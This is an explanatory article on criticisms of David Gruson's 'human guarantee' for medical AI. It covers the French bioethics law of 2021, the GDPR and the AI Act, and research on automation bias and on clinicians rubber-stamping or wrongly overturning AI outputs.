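# Criticisms of David Gruson's human guarantee for medical AI

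## What is the human guarantee, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The human guarantee (*garantie humaine* in French) is the principle that doctors and hospitals may use artificial intelligence (AI) only under human supervision. The French health lawyer David Gruson has promoted it since 2017 through Ethik-IA, an informal group of health professionals and people who work on medical algorithms. The idea contributed to the law of 2 August 2021, the first French bioethics law to deal with AI, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has adopted some of its vocabulary.

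Gruson ran a university hospital before he founded Ethik-IA, and he taught genetics law at the Paris-Descartes medical faculty. In mid-July 2019 he joined Jouve, a French company with its own data centres, now called Luminess, as he told a parliamentary committee that September. By 2022 he directed its health programme. The company digitises hospitals' medical records, helps them plan their use of AI and supports them on its ethical regulation, according to his August 2022 article *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*. His employer therefore has a commercial interest in the kind of regulation he recommends, though he proposed the human guarantee before he joined the company.

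When Gruson made the proposal, most medical AI in use was trained to recognise disease in images, such as scans and photographs of the skin or retina. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised its first image-reading algorithm for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. One worry about such tools was that doctors often cannot see how the algorithm arrives at its answer. Another was that an algorithm that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the version the hospital bought. Gruson wanted people to keep control of these tools without slowing their spread, and the second aim shaped the proposal as much as the first.

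### Supervision at critical points

Gruson first gave Parliament a broad definition, telling deputies on 23 October 2018 that any use of algorithmic medicine should be conditional on human supervision of the process (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018). At a hearing on 4 September 2019, he narrowed this to "a certain degree" of supervision at critical points, because supervision at every step could block the improvement of the algorithms (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2019).

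A critical point is a stage in the design or use of an AI system at which Gruson thinks people must supervise it. He gave the deputies no general list of these points, so hospitals and developers would have to find them case by case. As an example, he cited a draft code of good practice for AI applied to genomic data, which Ethik-IA had written with the Imagine institute at the Necker hospital in Paris. The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the French health authority, would then circulate such codes as recommendations. In his 2022 article, Gruson adds that health professionals, patients and designers should choose the points together.

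This leaves the definition unclear about how much supervision is enough. A hospital director can learn from it who should discuss that question, but little else. Gruson left this open intentionally. He explains in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation* (2019) that he wanted the norm stated in general terms so that practitioners could work out their own ways of applying it.

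At the 2018 hearing, Gruson distinguished technical control from quality control and placed the human guarantee under quality control. The manufacturer is responsible for technical control, which means testing the software, including its code, before sale and at intervals afterwards. Quality control covers the data that go into the algorithm and, once it is in use, whether it remains medically effective and whether its users supervise it closely enough. Gruson rejected the popular demand that developers publish their code, which he thought would be useless to patients and would help less ethical competitors.

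In 2019, responding to the worry about opaque algorithms, he told the deputies that he doesn't really know how his car works but can tell when it isn't working. A car breakdown is usually obvious, however, whereas an algorithm that overlooks a tumour returns a report that looks like any other normal report. Much of the later criticism is about whether doctors can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

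### Why Gruson asked for a light law

Gruson calls his approach "positive regulation", by which he means relying mostly on good-practice recommendations, with as little binding law as possible. It rests on a ranking of risks that does not begin with the dangers of AI. He presented this ranking to the Assemblée nationale in 2018 as a three-level pyramid.

He put too little innovation at the top. His main example was chronic kidney failure. French payment rules favoured dialysis in large centres, three sessions a week, over home dialysis and transplants, although these are often better for the patient. If health authorities compared the number of kidney patients in each area with their access to the alternatives, they could see where care was going wrong. He put over-regulation second, because strict French rules would drive patients and doctors towards algorithms designed outside Europe and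 not subject to European ethical rules. He imagined a patient who declines to see the ophthalmologist, asks for the image of his retina and emails it to an American company. Only some patients could afford to do this, so the practice would also weaken the solidarity on which French health insurance is based.

Gruson put the risks that come from AI itself at the bottom. Doctors might let the algorithm make their decisions, and patients might in effect hand over their consent, much as viewers drift into watching whatever Netflix suggests. The interests of the individual also conflicted with those of the group, because a learning algorithm sets aside outlying data, which in medicine means setting aside some patients. Gruson accepted that these risks were real but said they were only potential, whereas the lack of data tools was already causing observable harm.

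Gruson's own evidence leaves the ranking open to question. The kidney example concerns payment rules and public health statistics, and he conceded at the hearing that it involved no very elaborate form of AI. It supports better use of health data much more than it supports light regulation of diagnostic algorithms. The comparison between observed and potential harm was also bound to become outdated, since it depended on how little AI hospitals were using in 2018. Gruson still kept to the ranking, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des pistes face aux enjeux éthiques* quotes him again naming blocked access to innovation as the main ethical risk.

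Gruson asked Parliament for legislative "moderation" and proposed two additions to the law: a duty on doctors to tell patients beforehand that an algorithm would help with the decision, and the principle of the human guarantee. He argued that existing liability rules already covered most of the damage that AI could cause. The one gap he saw was that the maker of a self-learning system might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen how it would develop, and he wanted a European scheme to cover such cases. He also warned against creating a new national regulator for algorithms, saying that even six months spent setting one up could do France irreparable harm.

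### Two kinds of review

Gruson proposed two practical tools. The first, proposed with the Société française de télémédecine, the French telemedicine society, would let a doctor who receives an algorithm's recommendation ask a more specialised doctor for a remote opinion. The second is the human guarantee college, a panel of doctors, other care staff and patient representatives that periodically re-examines cases handled with AI.

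Some of these tools check individual results, while others check how an algorithm performs across many patients. A radiologist who examines a lung scan, compares it with the suspicious spots an algorithm has marked and only then signs the report is carrying out an individual review, often called "human in the loop". This review can catch a tumour the algorithm missed. But if the hospital replaces its scanner and the algorithm goes from missing one tumour in twenty to missing one in ten, no single scan will reveal the change. Somebody has to collect many cases, find out which patients turned out to have cancer and count the misses. This is system-level review, whether it takes the form of a test, an audit or a college. It can lead the hospital to correct or withdraw the algorithm, but usually too late to help the patients whose tumours were missed.

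Ethik-IA presented its "five keys" for regulating medical AI in February 2018, and Gruson reprints them in his 2019 article. They define the human guarantee as regular checks on the algorithm's proposals, some targeted and some random, together with a second human opinion whenever a patient or a professional wants one. People who argue about the human guarantee often have only one of these two parts in mind.

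Human review can fail in more than one way. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, a radiologist might notice something odd on a scan but accept the algorithm's reading anyway. Rubber-stamping is approving an AI output without examining it. Better training might help a doctor who defers to the algorithm, but it will do little for one who doesn't have time to review each report.

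Individual review is vulnerable to both automation bias and rubber-stamping, since the clinician usually has the AI's answer in view and a queue of patients waiting. A college has more distance. Gruson suggested in 2019 that its members ask how they would have handled the case without AI. This is a sensible guard against automation bias, although members who already know the algorithm's answer may still lean towards it. The format does not protect a college from rubber-stamping.

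### From Ethik-IA to the law of 2021

The idea spread quickly. Ethik-IA began its work in 2017 and took part in the public consultation for the AI mission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy. Gruson then co-led a working group on AI and robotics with the computer scientist Claude Kirchner for the national ethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE). The CCNE approved its *Avis 129* (2018), an opinion on the coming bioethics law, after a plenary session on 18 September 2018 and published it a week later, according to the date on its *Summary of Opinion 129* (2018).

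In that opinion the committee asked Parliament to write the human guarantee into law as a fundamental principle. It also held that regulation which blocked digital health would be unethical, a ranking of risks that Gruson shares. The agreement is less impressive because Gruson had led the working group. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE alerte sur les risques de l'usage galopant du numérique*, the committee followed all the group's proposals except a plan to turn the CCNE into a broader ethics committee. On one point the committee went further than the formula Gruson gave Parliament a year later. It called for human supervision of every use of digital technology in health, without mentioning critical points.

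Article 11 of the government's bioethics bill took up the subject. At the September 2019 hearing, Gruson praised the article as a very good balance. The deputy Thibault Bazin told the witnesses that he could not quite find in the text the virtues they saw there. For deputies who wanted more protection, Gruson suggested putting the words "garantie humaine" into the law, along with a yearly report to Parliament on how the health system was applying the principle.

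The article became Article 17 of the law of 2 August 2021, which created Article L. 4001-3 of the Public Health Code, on AI in medical devices. As Gruson acknowledges, Parliament left the phrase "human guarantee" out of the law, though it appears in the government's explanatory memorandum and impact study. He had asked for a light law, and the one Parliament passed was lighter than he had suggested.

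### How far did the idea travel?

Gruson claims that his principle has had wide influence abroad. He told the deputies in 2019 that the European Commission and the WHO had taken it up, and he wrote in his 2022 article that it was included in the WHO's guidance of June 2021, the Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020 and Article 14 of the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

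The WHO claim is well supported. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the International Telecommunication Union's reissue of the WHO guidance, recommends a "human warranty" with "critical points of supervision" that professionals, patients and designers identify through discussion. The aim is to keep a learning algorithm "medically effective" and "ethically responsible", the same two conditions that Gruson had set for his college in print in January 2019. Such a close match is unlikely to be chance, and Gruson was in a position to contribute because he attended as an observer, listed in the acknowledgements as "David Gruson, Jouve, France". However, he was not one of the twenty experts on whose views the WHO based the guidance, and the passage on human warranty does not cite him. The guidance has no legal force, and human warranty is one device under one of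 its six principles.

The evidence that Gruson's proposal influenced the AI Act is much weaker. He treats "human oversight", the subject of Article 14, as the English name for his principle, and presents the article as a direct continuation of Ethik-IA's work. Article 14 does resemble his proposal in requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, but the general idea was in European law before Ethik-IA existed. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 already gave people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. Gruson cites no document that traces Article 14 back to his proposal, so the most one can say is that he and the Commission had similar aims.

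Others have also used the phrase. In October 2026 the oncologist Jean-Emmanuel Bibault, a specialist in medical AI, published a first novel called *La Garantie Humaine*, about a society that AI controls. What's Up Doc's *La garantie humaine n'est pas la solution* (2026) takes its title from his verdict that the human guarantee is not the solution. The novel's setting extends well beyond hospitals, as do many of the arguments that bear on Gruson's proposal.

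Critics repeatedly raise four objections: the law is too vague for a hospital to know what to do, review of AI outputs turns into a formality, clinicians defer to the AI, and hospitals will struggle to staff collective review. The objection about vagueness concerns the French law, and the one about staffing applies to Gruson's own colleges. The objections about formality and deference concern human oversight of AI in general, and those who raise them rarely mention him.

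## Does French law say what the human guarantee requires?

Article L. 4001-3 of the Public Health Code, usually cited as the legal basis of the human guarantee, does not require anyone to check an AI system's output. It obliges doctors to make sure that patients know about the AI and obliges designers to make it explainable, but it goes little further. The charge of vagueness therefore applies mainly to Parliament. It also applies in part to Gruson, because he told the deputies that the bill put his principle into law.

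### What Article L. 4001-3 contains

The first of the article's four paragraphs in the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2021) applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device whose algorithm learned from massive data. The professional must make sure that the patient is told about this use and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. The professional does not have to tell the patient personally, so a colleague or perhaps a leaflet would be enough.

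Under the second paragraph, the professionals involved in the patient's care must know about the algorithm too. They must also have access to the patient data it used and to its results, but this does not oblige them to examine the results.

The third paragraph requires designers to ensure that users can understand how the algorithm works, but Parliament set no test for whether they have done so. A manufacturer could explain only in general terms how it trained the software, which would do little to help a radiologist who wants to know why the software did not flag a particular shadow on a scan.

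Under the fourth paragraph, the health minister must consult the HAS and the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and then issue an order on which devices the article covers and how professionals should use them. That order could include rules on supervision. But the implementing texts were still in preparation in February 2026, four and a half years after the law, according to *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), the consultation draft of a guide by the HAS and the CNIL. The draft urges doctors and hospitals to anticipate these texts, which is difficult while their content is unknown.

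The article does not use the words "garantie humaine" or require a second opinion, periodic review or a human guarantee college. It sets no penalty of its own, although a doctor who fails to inform a patient may still run a legal risk under other rules. It also does not cover software that is not a medical device. That can include a generative AI tool that translates between a doctor and a patient, even though a mistranslated symptom could do real harm.

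### What Parliament took out

Earlier versions of the bill contained more. In June 2020, *Amendement n° 1469*, by the bill's rapporteur (Berta, 2020), required a record of what the algorithm had done and which data it had used. Berta's explanatory note also listed validation of the results by a health professional as an aim, but no clause in the amendment requires it.

By May 2021 the text before the deputies contained a rule that no medical decision could rest on an algorithm alone. The rapporteur persuaded them to delete it. His *Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021) lists the deletion first among its aims and gives no reason for it. Of all the versions of the text, this one came closest to Gruson's principle because it would have required a person to make the decision, though a doctor could still have glanced at the result and signed without reviewing it carefully.

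| | Amendment of June 2020 | Amendment of May 2021 | Law of August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the patient must know | Beforehand | Beforehand | No time stated |
| Record of the algorithm's actions | Yes | No | No |
| Designers must make it explainable | No | No | Yes |
| A professional must check the result | No | No | No |

Gruson had wanted two of the lost provisions. He had asked for a duty to inform patients beforehand, and at the 2019 hearing he praised the bill for providing traceability. The final law added the paragraph on explainability, but that paragraph puts a duty on manufacturers and does not change the hospital's own supervision.

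Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l'IA* reports that the debate on assisted reproduction overshadowed parliament's examination of the article, in which seven amendments fell and four were inadmissible. One that fell, Ménard's *Amendement n° 547* (2021), would have required algorithms to be readable and understandable to the doctors who use them. It would have added a sentence to a paragraph that the rapporteur's amendment replaced.

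Some readers find the human guarantee in the final text. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* presents Article 17 as enshrining the principle, and quotes the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu, who summarises it as humans keeping control of the machine and staying at the centre of the decision. Article 17 partly supports this reading, since it assumes that a professional decides to use the device and that there is an interpretation to pass on. But assuming that a doctor is present doesn't oblige the doctor to check anything, and nearly all the duties in Article 17 concern information.

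### The objections of September 2019

Gruson heard a version of this complaint two years before the law passed. Thibault Bazin, the deputy who did not see the virtues that the witnesses saw in the bill, also thought that it lacked a proper definition of AI and could not inspire confidence as it stood. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he asked who would certify algorithms and what would happen to tools that were not strictly medical devices. Parliament eventually left those tools out of the law.

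Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national council of the doctors' professional body, made a more practical objection, speaking personally because the body had not yet settled its position. As he understood the bill, doctors would have to explain to patients how an algorithm worked, and the great majority could not because nobody had trained them. He found "a kind of offhandedness" in the text and expected a long implementing decree to fill the gaps. Otherwise the law would merely require doctors to inform patients about an algorithm that the doctors themselves might not understand, and then leave the doctors responsible for the decision. Uzan, who had run a department of 80 doctors, did not mind responsibility but wanted the means to exercise it.

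Both men were criticising the government's bill, not human supervision. Uzan wanted more supervision, along with certified algorithms and better instructions from manufacturers. The paragraph on explainability later gave designers a duty of their own, which met part of his request. The detailed implementing text he was counting on was still missing in February 2026.

Gruson had a good answer to Bazin's idea of a French certificate. In December 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that software that helps doctors prescribe can be a medical device. It had also ruled, he said, that no country may demand its own prior authorisation on top of the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements. He thought the ruling probably extended to diagnostic algorithms. If so, a French certificate was legally difficult. However, the ruling applies before a product reaches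 the market, and Uzan was worried about what happens afterwards. Gruson himself thought the human guarantee was mainly of practical value at that later stage. A ban on national authorisation does not stop Parliament from telling hospitals how to supervise a tool they already use.

Gruson largely accepted the charge of vagueness because he preferred HAS recommendations to detailed law. He told the deputies that every tightening of the text would reduce the capacity to innovate, and that a bioethics law that Parliament revises every seven years is far too slow for AI. The timing of HAS guidance has since weakened this argument. The HAS issued a guide to choosing digital medical devices in 2023, but its general guide on using AI in care, written with the CNIL, came out on 27 November 2026, more than seven years after the hearing. The general guidance therefore took as long as the legislative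 cycle he thought too slow.

Gruson suggested two additions to the deputies. Adding the words "garantie humaine" would have changed little on its own, because somebody would still have had to define them. His other suggestion, a yearly report to Parliament, was better, but Article 17 does not provide for one. Gruson wanted the report to establish whether colleges existed, whether training was developing and whether the ministry was funding research on supervision. It would also have given deputies a regular occasion to ask about the missing order.

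Part of the disagreement came from what Gruson counted as a human guarantee. At the hearing, he said that the duty to inform the patient beforehand translated the principle into law. But a hospital can tell every patient that it uses an algorithm without having anyone check the results. Bazin was right that the text did not contain what its defenders thought it did.

### Who takes the blame?

Gruson had also defended a light law in 2018 by arguing that existing liability rules already covered most harm from AI. This is still broadly true for doctors. Renner and colleagues found no special liability regime for professionals who use AI. Under the ordinary rules, doctors remain entirely responsible for acts that AI assisted, and answer for how much autonomy they gave the tool. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and closes part of the gap that Gruson saw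 for self-learning systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

A patient whose tumour an algorithm missed would have somebody to sue, but the doctor still would not know how much checking would have been enough. Courts decide that afterwards, case by case, under liability law. Without an accepted standard, the doctor cannot be sure in advance what a court will decide, so a vague law leaves the doctor with much of the risk.

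The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, so it is a criticism of human oversight in general, not of French medicine.

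A French doctor could easily end up in that position. The manufacturer sets the algorithm's sensitivity, and the hospital decides whether to buy it and how many scans each radiologist must read in a day, but the radiologist signs the report. The comparison is weaker when the doctor can look at the same scan and form an independent view, because the doctor then has real control. It is strongest when treatment depends mostly on an AI prediction and there are no other clinical findings to check it against. Renner and colleagues mention this situation as one where patients might need fuller information in advance.

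Their advice may add to the pressure. They want hospitals to guarantee a doctor's freedom to disagree with the AI, but they also suggest that a doctor who departs from its result may need to record the medical reasons in the patient's file. They don't ask this of a doctor who follows the result, so agreeing is less work and may feel safer. They also discuss screening programmes in which nobody reviews every result, which they consider unlawful at present. For these, they suggest exploring whether the public fund that compensates victims of no-fault medical accidents could cover harm from AI errors.

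Julie Allouche also found the human guarantee weakest on responsibility. Her 2021 master's thesis, *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, is one of the few works to examine Gruson's principle itself. After interviewing seven people, a mix of AI tool designers and health professionals, she judged the principle "necessary, but insufficient". She concluded that it only partly protects doctors and patients, but that it is a first step towards public trust and gives concrete form to the doctor's role. Seven interviews cannot show how widespread these opinions were, and in 2021 her interviewees can have had little experience of the new law. The thesis is better evidence that people in the field recognised the problem Uzan described than that the principle fails in practice.

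### What European law adds

European law already contains most of the rule that the deputies deleted in May 2021, so the deletion matters less than it seems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless that person explicitly consents or a specific law allows them. Renner and colleagues conclude that neither exception works for care in France, because no law authorises such decisions and consent is generally a poor basis when the patient depends on the doctor. The professional in charge of the patient must therefore supervise every care decision that involves AI. They add that this supervision must go beyond simple validation, citing a Court of Justice ruling on bank credit scores.

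On this reading, the GDPR would require human supervision of each decision about a patient, which is stricter than Gruson's proposal of supervision at critical points. A screening programme in which no professional looks at the scans the algorithm has cleared appears to break the rules, however accurate the algorithm. A human guarantee college that re-examined a sample of cases could add to the individual review but could not replace it. This reading comes from a draft by two public authorities, and a court might disagree. Still, French doctors' clearest duty of human supervision comes from the GDPR, not the bioethics law.

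The AI Act sets out in detail what supervision involves, while Article L. 4001-3 contains nothing comparable. Snitem (2025), the French medical technology industry association, notes that the Act's high-risk category includes medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot anomalies, depart from their output and stop them safely. Those people must also be able to guard against automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

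The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that the AI Act's rule on automation bias will be enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they argue that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. They question how anyone could enforce a duty about awareness, and want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI and to hold providers and deployers accountable. Their criticism concerns the European law, but it also applies to a French hospital, where a manufacturer can put a warning on the screen but cannot give the radiologist more time for each scan.

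Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of these devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the deadline to August 2028 at the latest, as part of its "digital omnibus" package to simplify EU digital rules. On either timetable, a hospital that buys an AI device in December 2026 cannot assume that its maker has had to comply.

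The terms are another obstacle. Winston Maxwell, who teaches law at Télécom Paris, calls the vocabulary of the European texts on human control "chaotic". The GDPR uses the term "human intervention", while the AI Act uses "human oversight", which becomes *contrôle humain* in French. Renner and colleagues use *contrôle humain* and *supervision humaine* interchangeably. They explain that the GDPR rule protects people's rights, while the AI Act rule protects the quality and safety of use. This distinction is useful, but a busy head of department is unlikely to draw it unaided. *Garantie humaine* is a further term and, unlike the others, is not defined in Article L. 4001-3 or the AI Act.

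### The guide of November 2026

The final guide from the HAS and the CNIL is the closest thing French hospitals have to an answer. According to Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, its eleven sheets cover the life of an AI system from governance to withdrawal, and it applies to AI in care whether or not the software is a medical device. Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, reports that doctors must check the CE mark, train in using the tool and validate each decision they make with its help. The guide creates no new obligations. Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*, values it for clarifying rules that were scattered across several texts and for answering practical questions, such as who must validate a report written by an AI.

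In the February draft, Renner and colleagues asked who should supervise, with what qualifications, when and for what proportion of cases, and they acknowledged that no standard existed for organising human control. They recommended that a person review every result when a decision has a major effect on the patient's care, and suggested lighter, targeted supervision for non-clinical uses. A clinical use with modest consequences falls between the two. Hospitals would write their own protocols for human control and regularly analyse incidents. Analysing incidents resembles part of what Gruson wants a college to do, although the chapter on human control does not mention colleges.

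This approach partly supports Gruson, who recommended relying on good practice. Guidance can also have more force than its status suggests. Since September 2025, the certification of French hospitals has included two criteria on AI, and according to the draft, its standard recommendations could serve as a reference in an audit or a lawsuit. Advice that nobody is strictly bound to follow may therefore still help a court decide what a careful doctor would have done, which could help or harm a doctor's case.

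The bioethics law is revised on a seven-year cycle and is next due for revision around 2028. Restoring the rule against decisions by an algorithm alone would add little to the GDPR. Parliament would help hospitals more by setting a deadline for the ministerial order and requiring it to specify who reviews AI results, when, and in what proportion of cases.

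## Does a clinician's review catch the algorithm's errors or only add a signature?

Gruson anticipated this objection. According to the Assemblée nationale record, in October 2018 he asked deputies to imagine an algorithm that draws on hundreds of thousands of cases and proposes a treatment with 99% certainty. He said the doctor might then become a button-pusher (*presse-bouton*) in fact, though not in law. He added that people might not notice, because they would be so satisfied with the overall improvement in care.

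The law has since moved closer to what happens in practice. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. Bank employees formally made each lending decision, but they never challenged the score, so the Court did not consider their role significant. *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the CNIL's research laboratory, starts from this case. By the same logic, a doctor who approves every AI proposal may not count as a human reviewer.

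Both rubber-stamping and automation bias can lead a doctor to simply approve the algorithm's output. Shorter queues would reduce rubber-stamping but might do little about automation bias, which affects attentive doctors too.

### Seventy-two seconds per patient

In autumn 2026 a French union of private-practice doctors, the Union française pour une médecine libre (UFML-S), attacked the British telehealth group HealthHero over "50 patients an hour" and "72 seconds per patient". The bioethics news site Gènéthique covered the attack under a headline in which the patient becomes a line of code and the doctor a signature. Fifty patients an hour works out to 72 seconds each, so the second figure looks like an average calculated from the first rather than a timing of real consultations.

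On its website, HealthHero describes a system in which an AI questionnaire takes the patient's history and other software summarises the case and drafts the prescription. "You just review and confirm," the company tells clinicians. It posted this description before the union's attack. HealthHero argues that there are too few clinicians for a growing number of patients, and that its system lets clinicians concentrate on the clinically critical steps. It also writes of "potential" consultations per hour, so the union's figure may describe what the system could handle rather than what doctors do today.

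A little over a minute may be enough to renew a routine prescription, but it is hardly enough to notice that the questionnaire left out an important symptom. The union also has an interest here, since its members compete with telehealth companies. It is in dispute with the booking platform Doctolib, whose planned AI assistant would answer patients' questions directly. According to What's Up Doc's *Doctolib lance un assistant IA pour les patients* (2026), the union fears that such tools will gradually replace doctors.

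The union was attacking a business model, not Gruson's principle, but the case is still awkward for him. A company could say it provides human supervision because a doctor confirms each prescription, and his definition sets no minimum time for that check.

Even doctors who have time to review the AI's result may find it safer to agree with it. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's result could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If the AI is right, overriding it also leads to the patient being harmed.

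According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human review of medical AI "symbolic reassurance" in the Lancet and argue that it often becomes cursory approval under time pressure. Their article and Toro-Tobon's are both opinion pieces about human oversight in general. Their explanations of why clinicians would rubber-stamp an algorithm's output are convincing, but neither these arguments nor the union's figures measure how often it happens.

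Bibault, a specialist in medical AI, remarks in What's Up Doc that the human guarantee is not the solution. His remark is even weaker evidence, because it does not specify which form of review he doubts or what he would put in its place.

### Doctors who look and still defer

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

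*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was not real, however, and the researchers made its suggestions wrong in 30% of the later cases. A hospital would probably stop using a tool that was wrong that often, or its radiologists would stop trusting it.

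More recent studies in pathology found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that share, but it made the errors larger. This suggests that giving doctors more time would make their errors smaller without stopping them from deferring to the AI. The result is tentative because the researchers had too little data left for a formal statistical test.

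*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) offers the best evidence that deference can be rare. In this randomised trial, pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment. The paper reports this as 0.2% of all readings, but one in ten of the AI's errors is a more useful measure of review, because a reviewer can only be misled when the AI is wrong. That rate is still far lower than the mammography experiment would suggest.

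Whether a clinician's review catches an error may depend largely on how convincing the wrong answer looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answers with their cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

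In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to persuasive or unpersuasive sources, and a doctor whom the AI has already convinced may judge its sources more favorably. But the difference is large, and the doctors were checking the sources, as a careful reviewer should.

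The explainability duty in Article L. 4001-3 rests on the assumption that doctors can judge an answer better if they understand it. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), casts doubt on this. Biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Although an explanation can expose a bad answer, it can also make clinicians more likely to believe it.

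### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Suppose an algorithm errs in 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 60% of these errors, which leaves 20, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 950 correct answers, which adds 19. The total falls from 50 errors to 39. If reviewers defer more to the algorithm and correct only 30% of its errors, 35 remain, and the same 19 wrongly overturned answers bring the total to 54, more than with no review. With these numbers, review helps only if reviewers correct more than 38% of the algorithm's errors.

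Chanda and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation for real doctors. Their AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those, but wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right.

| | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, attentive reviewers | 50 of 1,000 | 30 (60%) | 19 (2%) | 39 |
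| Invented example, deferential reviewers | 50 of 1,000 | 15 (30%) | 19 (2%) | 54 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 | 31 (34%) | 67 (10%) | 128 |

The doctors did much better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have done better still. In 61 of the 67 decisions where they overruled a correct AI, the doctors had stuck to their own wrong first answer, so deference was not the main reason for the gap. Barot describes wider research in which some people accept an algorithm's advice too readily, while others reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. A campaign that targets only automation bias could push doctors towards rejecting good advice.

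The more accurate the algorithm, the more easily reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. If Gruson's 99% figure is accurate, the algorithm makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers who wrongly overturn 2% of its correct outputs add about 20 errors, so the total doubles even if they catch all 10 of the algorithm's. With such a tool, a doctor who simply approves every output, as Gruson feared, would do less harm than one who overturns slightly too many.

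Barot cites a 2021 study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictional psychiatric patients. They did about equally well with and without an algorithm's recommendations, and worse than the algorithm alone in both cases. *AI Consilium* concludes from three randomised trials published between 2024 and 2026 that doctors working with AI do not automatically do better than the AI alone. The earliest trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

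There are two reasons not to dismiss the reviewers on this evidence. First, error counts weigh all mistakes equally, but missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. A reviewer who adds several small errors may be worth having if they also prevent a fatal one. Second, most of these experiments used written cases or exam questions, whereas a doctor with a patient in the room can feel the lump, ask another question or learn that the scan belongs to somebody else.

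Screening programmes show how doctors work with AI under real conditions. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each image. In the AI group, the AI marked suspicious areas and sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening. They did 44% fewer readings and raised few extra false alarms.

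The trial is strong evidence for using AI in screening, and it supports Gruson's view that blocking innovation does harm. It is weaker evidence for review because it compared radiologists with and without AI and had no group in which the AI decided alone. Its results therefore don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

### What a reviewer needs

Maxwell (2023), in *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques*, sets three conditions for effective human control: the reviewer must know how the algorithm works and where its limits are, think the decision through in its context, and have the authority and practical means to change it. Maxwell lists *garantie humaine* among the European terms for human control, but his argument covers banks and public authorities as much as hospitals.

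A signature after 72 seconds would probably fail the second condition, whatever the doctor's qualifications. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a commentary in npj Digital Medicine that lists similar conditions (knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene) and explicitly adds time. Hospitals could check how long a review took much more easily than whether the doctor thought it through.

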